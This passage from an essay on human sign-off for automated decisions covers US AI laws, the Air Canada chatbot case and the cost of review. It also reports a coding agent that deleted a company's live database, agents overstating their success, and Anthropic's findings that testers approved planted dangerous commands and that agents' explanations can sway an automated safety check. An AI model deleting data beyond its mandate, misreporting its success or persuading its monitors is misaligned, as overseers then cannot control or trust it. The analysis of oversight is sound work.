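Colorado's position is the least settled. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Under a court order, xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction against the new law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that, as of 27 November, the rules were still awaiting a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication. If the 28 days run from the adoption on 19 November, they end on 17 December. The attorney general has agreed not to pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's motion or in the 14 days after it. He may therefore never pursue a company that violates the law in January. Waiting to comply would still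 be unwise, because the company could face discrimination claims under other laws.

### What counts as a human decision

Though their wording varies, the stricter of these laws tend to require that the reviewer have competence, information, time and the authority to change the result. If any employee's click of approval counted, all of these laws would be easy to satisfy.

California's privacy rules count a human as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Colorado's bill also requires training and authority, and the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". She must have enough information to understand the software's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind the result. The airline's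 clerk would therefore have to open the flight record as well as read the recommendation.

Time is the least explicit condition in the texts. None of them sets a minimum number of minutes, but the other conditions imply that the reviewer must have enough time, because nobody can consider primary evidence in six seconds. A 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong found that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that its software had flagged for denial. Cigna disputed the account. If the account is right, licensed physicians with full authority signed those denials, and a rule requiring only a clinician's signature would have permitted them.

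Courts have begun to examine whether human sign-off involved meaningful review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated. Uber needed evidence of what its reviewers knew and did. An organisation that keeps no such records may lose even if its reviewers were careful.

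Real human involvement exempts a decision from California's privacy rules, but not from Colorado's AI law. Without that involvement, a California business must give notice and let people opt out, or else offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that only businesses covered by the state's privacy law have these duties. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that Colorado's full set of duties applies even where a person makes the final decision, as long as the software's output was more than a minor factor.

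The October draft of Colorado's rules went further and presumed that software had influenced a decision whenever a person saw its score or recommendation and then decided the same way. *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the example of a tool that scores employees for promotion. The presumption would apply even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read every file, and the employer would have to rebut it. This seems harsh on conscientious managers, who will often agree with a good tool. But California's approach gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer who looks adequate on paper.

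SB 947 sets a lower standard than either. An earlier draft required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted law requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision, and allows this to be done with the same data the software used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer for low output because a faulty scanner missed a third of her parcels. If the manager reviewing the recommendation checks it against the scanner's log, the two will match. If he asks the packer's supervisor, he may learn about the faulty scanner. Either check appears to satisfy the statute, even though checking the log would not reveal the error.

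### Liability for what the software does

A company remains responsible for its software whether or not the law requires sign-off. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and its staff refused to pay.

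Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the policy elsewhere on the website, because he had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

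The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was trivial, but the case is still useful for sorting actions. The chatbot only answered a question, and Moffatt bought a ticket because of the answer. Most companies would put answering questions under "act alone" because they assume information changes nothing, but a statement about what a customer is owed deserves a more severe harm grade than one about where her bag is.

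Colorado's bill treats responsibility the same way. Neither using the software nor complying with the bill is a defence to liability under other laws. The bill also voids contract terms that would make the vendor or the customer pay for the other's discriminatory use of the software.

### Acts that must come from a person

Some acts take legal effect only if a particular person performs them. A witness has to swear her own oath, and a US airline flight needs a release from both its captain and a dispatcher before it leaves. Software can prepare the papers, but approval from whoever happens to be on duty would not be enough.

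United Airlines used an argument of this kind on 11 November 2026, when it banned customers' own AI agents from booking flights. At check-in, passengers must acknowledge that their bags contain no prohibited items, such as explosives, and United says only a human can do this, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. The argument has some merit, because the declaration is useful when the person making it knows what she packed and can be held responsible for lying, and neither is true of an agent.

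But the argument supports a much smaller ban than the one United adopted, because it covers only one step at check-in. An agent could fill in everything else and leave that screen to the passenger. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that United's website terms bar agents even if a person supervises or approves what they do. The ban therefore applies at level 5 of the ten-level scale as well as at level 8. It is also a term of United's contracts, and Travel Noire notes that United did not claim federal authorities had prohibited AI-assisted booking.

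United's other stated reason is security, since an agent with a customer's login could make unintended purchases or spend the customer's miles. That risk is real and applies to booking as well as check-in. United also has a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "to create another middleman". Analyst Henry Harteveldt made a similar point in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, adding that flight searches cost airlines money and that bots would make many more of them.

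Other airlines involve the customer at different points. Southwest lets customers search for flights inside ChatGPT but sends them to its own website to pay. Delta allows authenticated agents to complete certain bookings and holds the customer responsible for authorising them. Southwest's design requires a person to approve each purchase without banning the agent, which suggests that United could have protected customers from unwanted bookings while restricting them less.

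United also says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice. If it uses software to detect agents, the software will mistake some human bookings for agents' bookings, and a passenger who booked her own ticket could lose her seat and find out at the airport. Under the six questions in the previous section, a person should approve such a cancellation before it takes effect.

### A right or a formality

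Defenders of these laws often argue that someone who loses her job or her benefits is owed a decision by a person who can understand what the loss means to her, hear about circumstances the rules left out, and answer for the result. If the laws are only meant to reduce mistakes, they should give way wherever software makes fewer. But few people would accept a criminal conviction by software with no judge, even if it convicted fewer innocent defendants. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) adds a democratic reason. It argues that whoever judges others should be open to judgement in the same way, and that a machine never is.

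Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than from a right to a human one, because human officials are also biased, inconsistent and often unable to explain themselves. His argument is strongest where the human alternative is a tired clerk with a large backlog.

Ben Green raises a more practical objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the checking that such policies expect of them. Sign-off then becomes a formality, and it does some harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever signed. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on human oversight of it.

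Business groups object to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado never estimated what its rules would cost companies, and asks for at least a year to comply. Colorado has partly conceded that cost can limit the right to review, since the right lapses when review is commercially unreasonable, which makes it fairly weak.

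The argument from rights seems sound for the gravest decisions, but it supports sign-off less than people tend to assume. A clerk who approves a refusal before the passenger knows about it hasn't heard from her, and so can't learn that she missed a funeral. If the passenger is owed a hearing, a review on request gives her more of one than sign-off beforehand does. Sign-off is still necessary where the harm arrives before any review could, as when a platform suspends a driver. Even then, the driver should have a chance to reply first, unless leaving her on the road is dangerous.

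It is still hard to judge from outside whether a review is real. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that commenters at Colorado's October hearing asked whether the test should be the independence and quality of the review or whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Outcomes are easier to count, but they can mislead, because a reviewer who confirms 500 decisions in a row may be checking excellent software carefully or just pressing a button. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know what she read, how long she took, and whether she would have noticed a wrong decision.

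## Calculating when review is worth its cost

A reviewer's chance of noticing a wrong decision also determines whether the review is worth paying for. After an organisation has sorted its actions and met its legal duties, it can still choose whether to automate many decisions or send them to a person. For these, it can compare the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

Take a refund that nobody reviews. Let p be the chance that the software is wrong and L the loss if the error stands. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such refunds, is p × L. Now suppose a clerk reviews it first. Her time costs c and the wait costs w. She catches a share d of the wrong decisions (the detection rate) and misses the rest, so the expected total becomes c + w + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is worthwhile when this total is below p × L, which simplifies to:

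p × L × d > c + w

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, and the right side is what review costs.

Suppose the software gets 2% of refunds wrong and each error loses the full amount. A careful check takes the clerk six minutes at $40 an hour, or $4, and the delay costs another $1 in calls from passengers. She catches 60% of the errors. On a $1,000 refund, review prevents an average loss of $12 for $5. On a $200 refund it prevents only $2.40, less than the review costs. Review breaks even on a refund of $5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $417.

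If the clerk catches only 20% of errors, the break-even point rises to $1,250, so more refunds go through without review even though the software is no safer. For example, an $800 refund has an expected loss of $16 if nobody reviews it. A careful clerk reduces the total cost to $11.40, including her time, while a careless one raises it to $17.80. With the careless clerk, the airline saves money by skipping review, but it loses the $4.60 that careful review would have saved.

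A low detection rate is therefore a reason to improve the review or find another control. An automatic comparison with a second flight database might cost ten cents and catch 30% of the errors, which would prevent $4.80 of loss on the same refund. If no affordable control reduces the loss enough, the software shouldn't make that decision.

### The reject option

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. The machine should answer only if its chance of being right is high enough, given the cost of declining to answer relative to the cost of an error. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining costs a fifth as much as an error, so the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*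 (1970) analyses how a machine can make fewer errors by declining to answer some cases, an idea that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to his work in 1957.

The refund formula reduces to Chow's rule if the reviewer is perfect and waiting costs nothing. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for language models. If acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking a person, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

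The right threshold therefore depends on the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold an economic quantity and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. The table shows how likely an error must be before a $5 review pays for itself.

| Refund | If the clerk catches 60% of errors | If she catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 14% | 42% |
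| $200 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.17% | 0.5% |

### Reviewers who are worse than the software

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost, as if the person who takes over did equally well on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the more general problem "learning to defer". In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it, so it would be better to use the model's uncertain answer. The calculation should likewise use a separate detection rate for each type of case, since a clerk who easily spots wrong fares may be very bad at spotting forged medical certificates.

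Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if only accuracy matters, the software should defer only when the expert is at least as likely to be right. They also explain why training the model first and then comparing its confidence with the expert's can fail. A simple model trained this way is fitted to every case, including those the expert would handle, so it may do badly on the cases it will decide alone.

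Their condition matters because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If f is the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision and K is the loss when she does, the rule becomes:

p × L × d > c + w + (1 − p) × f × K

The extra term can be large because most of the decisions the clerk reviews are correct. If she wrongly changes 1% of correct refunds, and each of these mistakes costs as much as one of the software's, the break-even point rises from $417 to about $2,270. If she wrongly changes more than about 1.2%, she introduces more errors than she removes, so review doesn't pay at any amount. An organisation can't detect this if it counts only the errors its reviewers catch.

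### When reviewers are scarce

The formula treats the cost of waiting as fixed, but each referral delays the cases behind it. The airline's two clerks can complete 160 six-minute reviews in an eight-hour day. If 200 refunds a day exceed $417, the backlog grows by 40 cases a day, and after a week a new case waits more than a day. If the average cost of waiting rises from $1 to $6, the break-even point doubles to $833.

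Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build this effect into the rule. Their software refers a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay it adds, so it refers fewer cases as the queue grows. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions and found that accounting for the queue mattered a great deal when experts were slow. Like DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, they assume the expert is always right, so an office would still have to factor in its own detection rate.

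An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers also has to choose which cases they see. Some errors are hard to correct even when a reviewer looks at them, so the cases most likely to be wrong are not always the most useful to review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose ranking cases by review value, which is the chance of error times how fixable the error is times its impact, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. But about 102 of the wrong answers it found could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk.

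That test used no human reviewers and counted an error as correctable only if the dataset supplied a definite correction. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they tended to be harder to fix. For an airline, this would be a poor trade-off if the hardest cases involved passengers with medical needs. A clerk who can't correct such a case can at least stop the decision and pass it to someone who can.

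### Whose loss counts

L should include everyone's losses from the error, not only those in the company's accounts. For a wrongly refused refund, that means the money the passenger doesn't get, the hours she spends on the phone, and any further harm, such as a missed rent payment. The airline may even record a gain, since it keeps money it owes her, but it has no right to count that as a benefit.

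Leaving out the customer's loss raises the threshold substantially. Suppose again that one wrongly refused passenger in ten complains, and that the airline counts only the losses it hears about. It will then set L at a tenth of its true value, which raises the break-even point for refusals from $417 to about $4,170. Few refunds are that large, so a clerk would review hardly any refusals, and the airline could still present this policy as the result of a careful calculation.

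Even with the passenger's loss counted, the formula doesn't support reviewing every small refusal, although the earlier sorting by harm assigned them all to review. If 2% of $60 refusals are wrong, reviewing each one costs $5 and prevents an average loss of 72 cents. The further harms would have to bring L to $417 before review paid for itself. An airline might still review them all because it thinks it owes refused passengers a person's attention, but it should know that this costs about $4.28 more per refusal than the money it saves. A cheaper policy is to review only refusals with at least a 14% chance of being wrong, and to give the other passengers an explanation and an easy appeal. This requires an error rate for each kind of refusal.

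### Where the error rate comes from

The most dependable estimate of p comes from similar decisions that someone has checked. The airline could draw a random sample of past refunds, have experienced staff work out each one from the original records, and count the errors separately for each type of case. Ten errors in a sample of 500 gives an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%. The break-even point could then be between about $230 and $830, so there is little point in debating whether to set the threshold at $400 or $420.

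The sample has to include decisions the software made alone. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets no feedback on whether an answer was right when it accepts that answer without review. If early results make the software look better than it is on one type of case, it will stop referring those cases, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. They start by assuming that the software is unreliable, and relax that assumption as reviewed cases accumulate.

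The software's stated confidence can be used to estimate p only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the software is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. If the same gap held for refunds, the software would report a 12% chance of error on a $60 refund and pay it without review, although the true chance of 21% would justify one.

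The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, so the errors in p were worst where a reviewer would be most useful. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. When the guess had to be within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance of success was 9.6%. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on the test as a whole, with average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%.

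Agents that carry out whole tasks may be worse judges of themselves. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. The agents tended to separate likely successes from failures better before starting a task than after reviewing their finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Asking them to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

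A general reputation for good calibration is not enough to rely on. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. The two best models scored 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newer models in the test.

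Calibration also varies between tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models asked for help. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy on loan applications by up to 38 percentage points, so a bank that relied on the average would send its staff far too many loans to review. It overestimated its accuracy on spotting toxic comments by up to 27 points.

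A company can partly correct for its software's overconfidence with a simple change, which is to present the software's proposed decision to it as someone else's when asking how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as a user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked.

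A language model can apply the referral formula, but it is probably safer still if someone else measures the error rate, p, and supplies it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to compare the cost of acting with the cost of asking. When they gave it an accuracy figure for each type of case, it chose correctly in almost every test. When they withheld the figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

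### Confident errors

Well-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily separate right decisions from wrong ones. If software is right 98% of the time and reports 98% confidence in every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which refunds to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about the standard measure of calibration, on which such software would have zero error. Some real models give nearly the same confidence every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

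Better signals may exist inside the models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used internal signals to predict whether agents would complete a task better than methods based on the agents' output could. But they tested fairly small models whose workings anyone can inspect, and companies that rent a commercial model usually can't see these signals.

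Even a good confidence score will miss errors that originate outside the software. Suppose the airline's software makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 refund decisions. In 150 of these, the flight database has the wrong arrival time, so the software processes a false record correctly and reports over 95% confidence. If the airline refers only decisions below 90% confidence to a clerk, at most 50 of the 200 errors can reach her. If she detects 60% of the errors she reviews, she catches at most 30. A perfect clerk would catch at most 50, and the other 150 would still go through.

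*Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. A confidence threshold works for ambiguous cases, where the software rates two answers as plausible, but the software may not detect that a case is unfamiliar, such as a new kind of ticket. *Removable Defects* cites a proof that when a system's abilities are limited, the best rule for declining cases may not be a threshold on its own confidence, and concludes that a separate mechanism should decide when to escalate.

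The airline can limit this problem by using several triggers. Its software might refer a decision if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the amount exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so high confidence can't cancel the other two. The airline could add triggers that don't depend on the software's own assessment, such as a disagreement between two flight databases. A small random sample of all decisions would also help, since it is the only one of these triggers that can find a kind of error nobody has thought of.

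### Many small decisions

The formula covers one decision at a time, so a series of decisions can escape review even if together they do a lot of damage. Reviewing a single $60 refund costs $5 and prevents 72 cents of expected loss, so it isn't worthwhile. But fifty such refunds to the same account total $3,000, all paid without anyone checking them. A fraudster who learns that the software pays up to $200 without review can also split a $1,000 claim into five.

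The airline can deal with this by applying the limit to the running total of each account's refunds. If refunds to one account are likely to be right or wrong together, L for the next refund should be the sum of all of them, including the new one. Under the $417 threshold, six refunds of $60 would go through, and the seventh, which brings the total to $420, would go to a clerk. She should see all seven, because the last one may look ordinary by itself.

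Errors can also be linked across customers. Suppose the software pays 1,000 refunds of $60 in a day. If each has a separate 2% chance of being wrong, the airline should expect to lose about $1,200, with little variation from day to day. If instead all 1,000 depend on one fare rule that has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is still $1,200, but the airline loses nothing on most days and $60,000 on a day when the rule is wrong.

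In the second case, the airline should have the rule reviewed. If an hour of a specialist's time costs $100 and she has a 60% chance of finding a fault in the rule, her review prevents an expected loss of $720 a day. Checking each refund separately would cost $5,000 a day, and a clerk working from the same faulty rule would approve them all. The airline therefore needs limits on the total refunded per customer, per rule and per day, which an automatic shut-off can enforce when nobody is watching.

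### Losses too large to average

A 2% chance of losing $500 and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, $10, so the formula treats them alike. But an airline that makes thousands of refund errors a year can pay for them out of revenue and adjust its threshold as it learns, while a company that loses everything in one error has no later decisions over which to average the loss. A low average cost per deletion would not have helped PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database.

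The estimate of p is also weakest for such losses. If software has handled 10,000 cases without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. With a possible loss of $100 million, the expected loss per decision could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000. Someone who wanted to avoid paying for review could choose a p low enough to justify skipping it, and no evidence would contradict that estimate for years. If the loss includes deaths, calculating L requires putting a dollar value on a life, and people reasonably disagree about that value.

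For these decisions, an organisation should first decide the worst result it will accept, then rule out actions that could cause a worse one, however small their expected loss. It might remove the software's permission to delete live data, or allow deletions only where an independent backup exists. It can then use the formula to set the threshold for deleting test data, where a mistake takes an engineer an afternoon to fix.

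## Making the approval step work

The refund calculation assumed a clerk who catches 60% of the software's errors. Researchers have often measured much lower rates, even among experienced professionals. A clerk who does well in a quiet hour also can't do much when a storm brings eleven times as many cases.

### What reviewers miss

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software didn't report it, or she may follow the software's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it.

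*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 on how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when something needed a response. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. The researchers had told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't, but those with the aid still followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six.

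Overall, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A manager who looked only at total accuracy would miss the new errors that came with the aid. Excessive trust doesn't seem to explain those errors, since the students thought the aid was less reliable than it was.

Experienced pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

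In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots noticed conflicts before agreeing to what the automation proposed. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents each, and every descent contained a conflict. Either the air traffic controller's instruction contained incompatible goals, or the flight computers carried out a sound instruction in the wrong way. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and did worse on those caused by the flight computers. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

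This result is a problem for anyone designing an approval screen. A clerk reviewing the cancellation of the Delta passenger's round trip would have looked for the outbound flight on the list of flights to cancel and found it. She would have caught the error only if she had also looked for changes that nobody requested.

A recent experiment suggests that people do no better with AI agents. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has for most of its history asked users before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the command in an approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more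 requests.

Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, in which a separate model screens each action. The check blocked 937 of the commands. The testers stopped only six that the check let through. Adding an average tester to the check would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it was about to replace most approval requests with the automated check. The testers also worked on an artificial project, and an engineer guarding her own company's database may well read more carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the check, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It also said that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people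 do this for long.

### What an approval rate can show

The earlier account reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%. Anthropic treats a rate that high as a sign that many people approve by reflex, which it calls approval fatigue. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. The table compares four reviewers of software that gets 2% of its decisions wrong.

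| Reviewer | Share approved | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error and never rejects a correct decision | 98% | 100% |
| Catches 60% and never rejects a correct decision | 98.8% | 60% |
| Rejects one case in fifty at random | 98% | 2% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |

The best reviewer and one who decides at random have the same approval rate. A rejection quota would therefore be a bad way to enforce care, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct decisions.

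Comparing different kinds of request is slightly more informative. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse some requests. But people reject plans over taste as well as mistakes, and most individual commands are harmless.

Records of what a reviewer opened, and for how long, are better evidence of review. At the insurer Cigna, software flagged claims whose diagnosis didn't match an approved list of tests and treatments, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reports that they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, and a former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims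 without examining them. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which two members accuse the company of failing to review claims as California requires.

If the former employees are right that the doctors saw no patient records, the main problem seems to have been the cost of review rather than a lack of attention. Even an alert doctor can't find an error in a file she hasn't opened. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process properly, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. By the reasoning of the previous section, these claims weren't worth the cost of review. Cigna denied them without it, and estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

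### Raising the detection rate

The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is a good argument for asking less often. If the designer doesn't reduce the number of requests, users will, and they tend to do it badly. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, many broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

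Letting an automated check clear the routine cases is safer, and it means that errors make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Suppose one in fifty of an airline's refunds is wrong, and the check sends a clerk the most doubtful tenth, which contains half of the errors. One in ten of her cases is then wrong. The other half of the errors go through without review, so the airline still needs to check a random sample of the remaining refunds.

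Showing the evidence before the recommendation should help too. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid were less vigilant and missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag. The students without the aid caught 97% of the same events, so the gauges were easy enough to read. An airline could show its clerk the flight record and the fare rule, ask her to enter what the passenger is owed, and only then reveal the software's answer, so that a match between the two is evidence that the answer is right.

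This takes longer, so it suits large refunds and a sample of small ones. It can also lead people to rely on the software too little. In some laboratory experiments, people who gave their own answer first then ignored the aid's answer even when they would have done better to rely on it. When the clerk and the software disagree, a second person should review the case before either answer takes effect.

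The software's explanation for its proposed action probably belongs at the end of the approval screen, if it appears at all. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its likely impact and the task history, so that they can decide quickly. Anthropic, by contrast, removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automated check so that they can't sway the check toward a bad decision. It found that including them, together with the results of earlier steps, made the check worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic tested software rather than human reviewers, but a tired reviewer is probably at least as easy to persuade.

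Olson and Sarter attribute part of their pilots' difficulty to poor feedback from the automation. An approval screen should therefore list every change the software will make and mark the ones nobody requested. A user is much more likely to notice an extra cancellation if the screen shows "Cancels two flights; you asked for one" than if it shows only a correct itinerary number above a button.

Reminders appear to do very little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do a similar task, either alone or in pairs. Some were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors, and neither did working with a partner. Only explaining automation bias and how to avoid it helped. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with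 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

A line such as "Please check carefully before approving" is therefore likely to be useless, and a second signature may not be worth the extra effort. The partners in the experiment also had multiplication problems to solve, much as people in most offices have other work to do. Two people might do better if they checked a case without seeing each other's answers, but Skitka didn't test this.

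#### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into their queue. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. If the airline's reviewers handle 160 cases an hour and one in fifty is planted, they will see about 26 planted errors in an eight-hour shift. Within a week the airline would have a usable estimate for the team as a whole.

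Estimating one person's catch rate takes longer. If a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which is too wide to justify praising or disciplining her. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

The planted cases have to be as subtle as the real ones, or the estimate will be too high. They must also be unable to take effect. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor changed only the text the tester saw, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. If an airline planted a wrong refusal by altering a real passenger's file, a reviewer would eventually approve it and the passenger would be refused.

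#### Time floors

A time floor stops a reviewer from approving a case until a minimum time has passed. A one-minute floor would have made Cigna's batches impossible, but doctors could still have waited out the minute without reading the file. A floor long enough for hard cases also wastes time on easy ones.

Minimum review times are more useful for exposing a staff shortage. With a one-minute minimum, ten reviewers can approve at most 600 cases an hour, however hard their manager pushes them. If 1,800 cases arrive in an hour, a visible queue forms. Without the minimum, reviewers would spend twenty seconds on each case and the shortage would stay hidden. On ordinary days, recording whether reviewers opened the underlying record is probably better than making them wait.

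#### Authority to refuse

Olson's review of cockpit research describes a "double bind" in which a person is responsible for a system but can't do everything needed to control it. Olson reports that separating responsibility from authority this way has led to poor operation in several fields. A reviewer can be in the same position even if her screen has a "refuse" button. Cigna's medical directors, for example, received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. If approving takes one click, refusing takes a five-minute form, and the reviewer has a target of twenty cases an hour, each refusal takes up the time she has for nearly two other cases.

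Approving and refusing a decision should be about equally easy, and refusals should be excluded from the speed target. The reviewer should be able to stop a decision without working out the right answer herself. When she sees a pattern of similar errors, she should be able to report it to someone who can suspend the rule behind them.

Telling people that they are accountable is not enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and imposed accountability on some of them, which had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps careful people feel more accountable to begin with, so it isn't clear that an employer could create the feeling. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An organisation that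 wants to know what its reviewers checked should consult its logs, because people can sincerely misreport what they did.

### Whether better design answers Green

The Cigna case closely fits Ben Green's objection to human oversight rules. A doctor's signature was on the letter denying payment for one patient's $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer found the test justified seven months after the patient had it.

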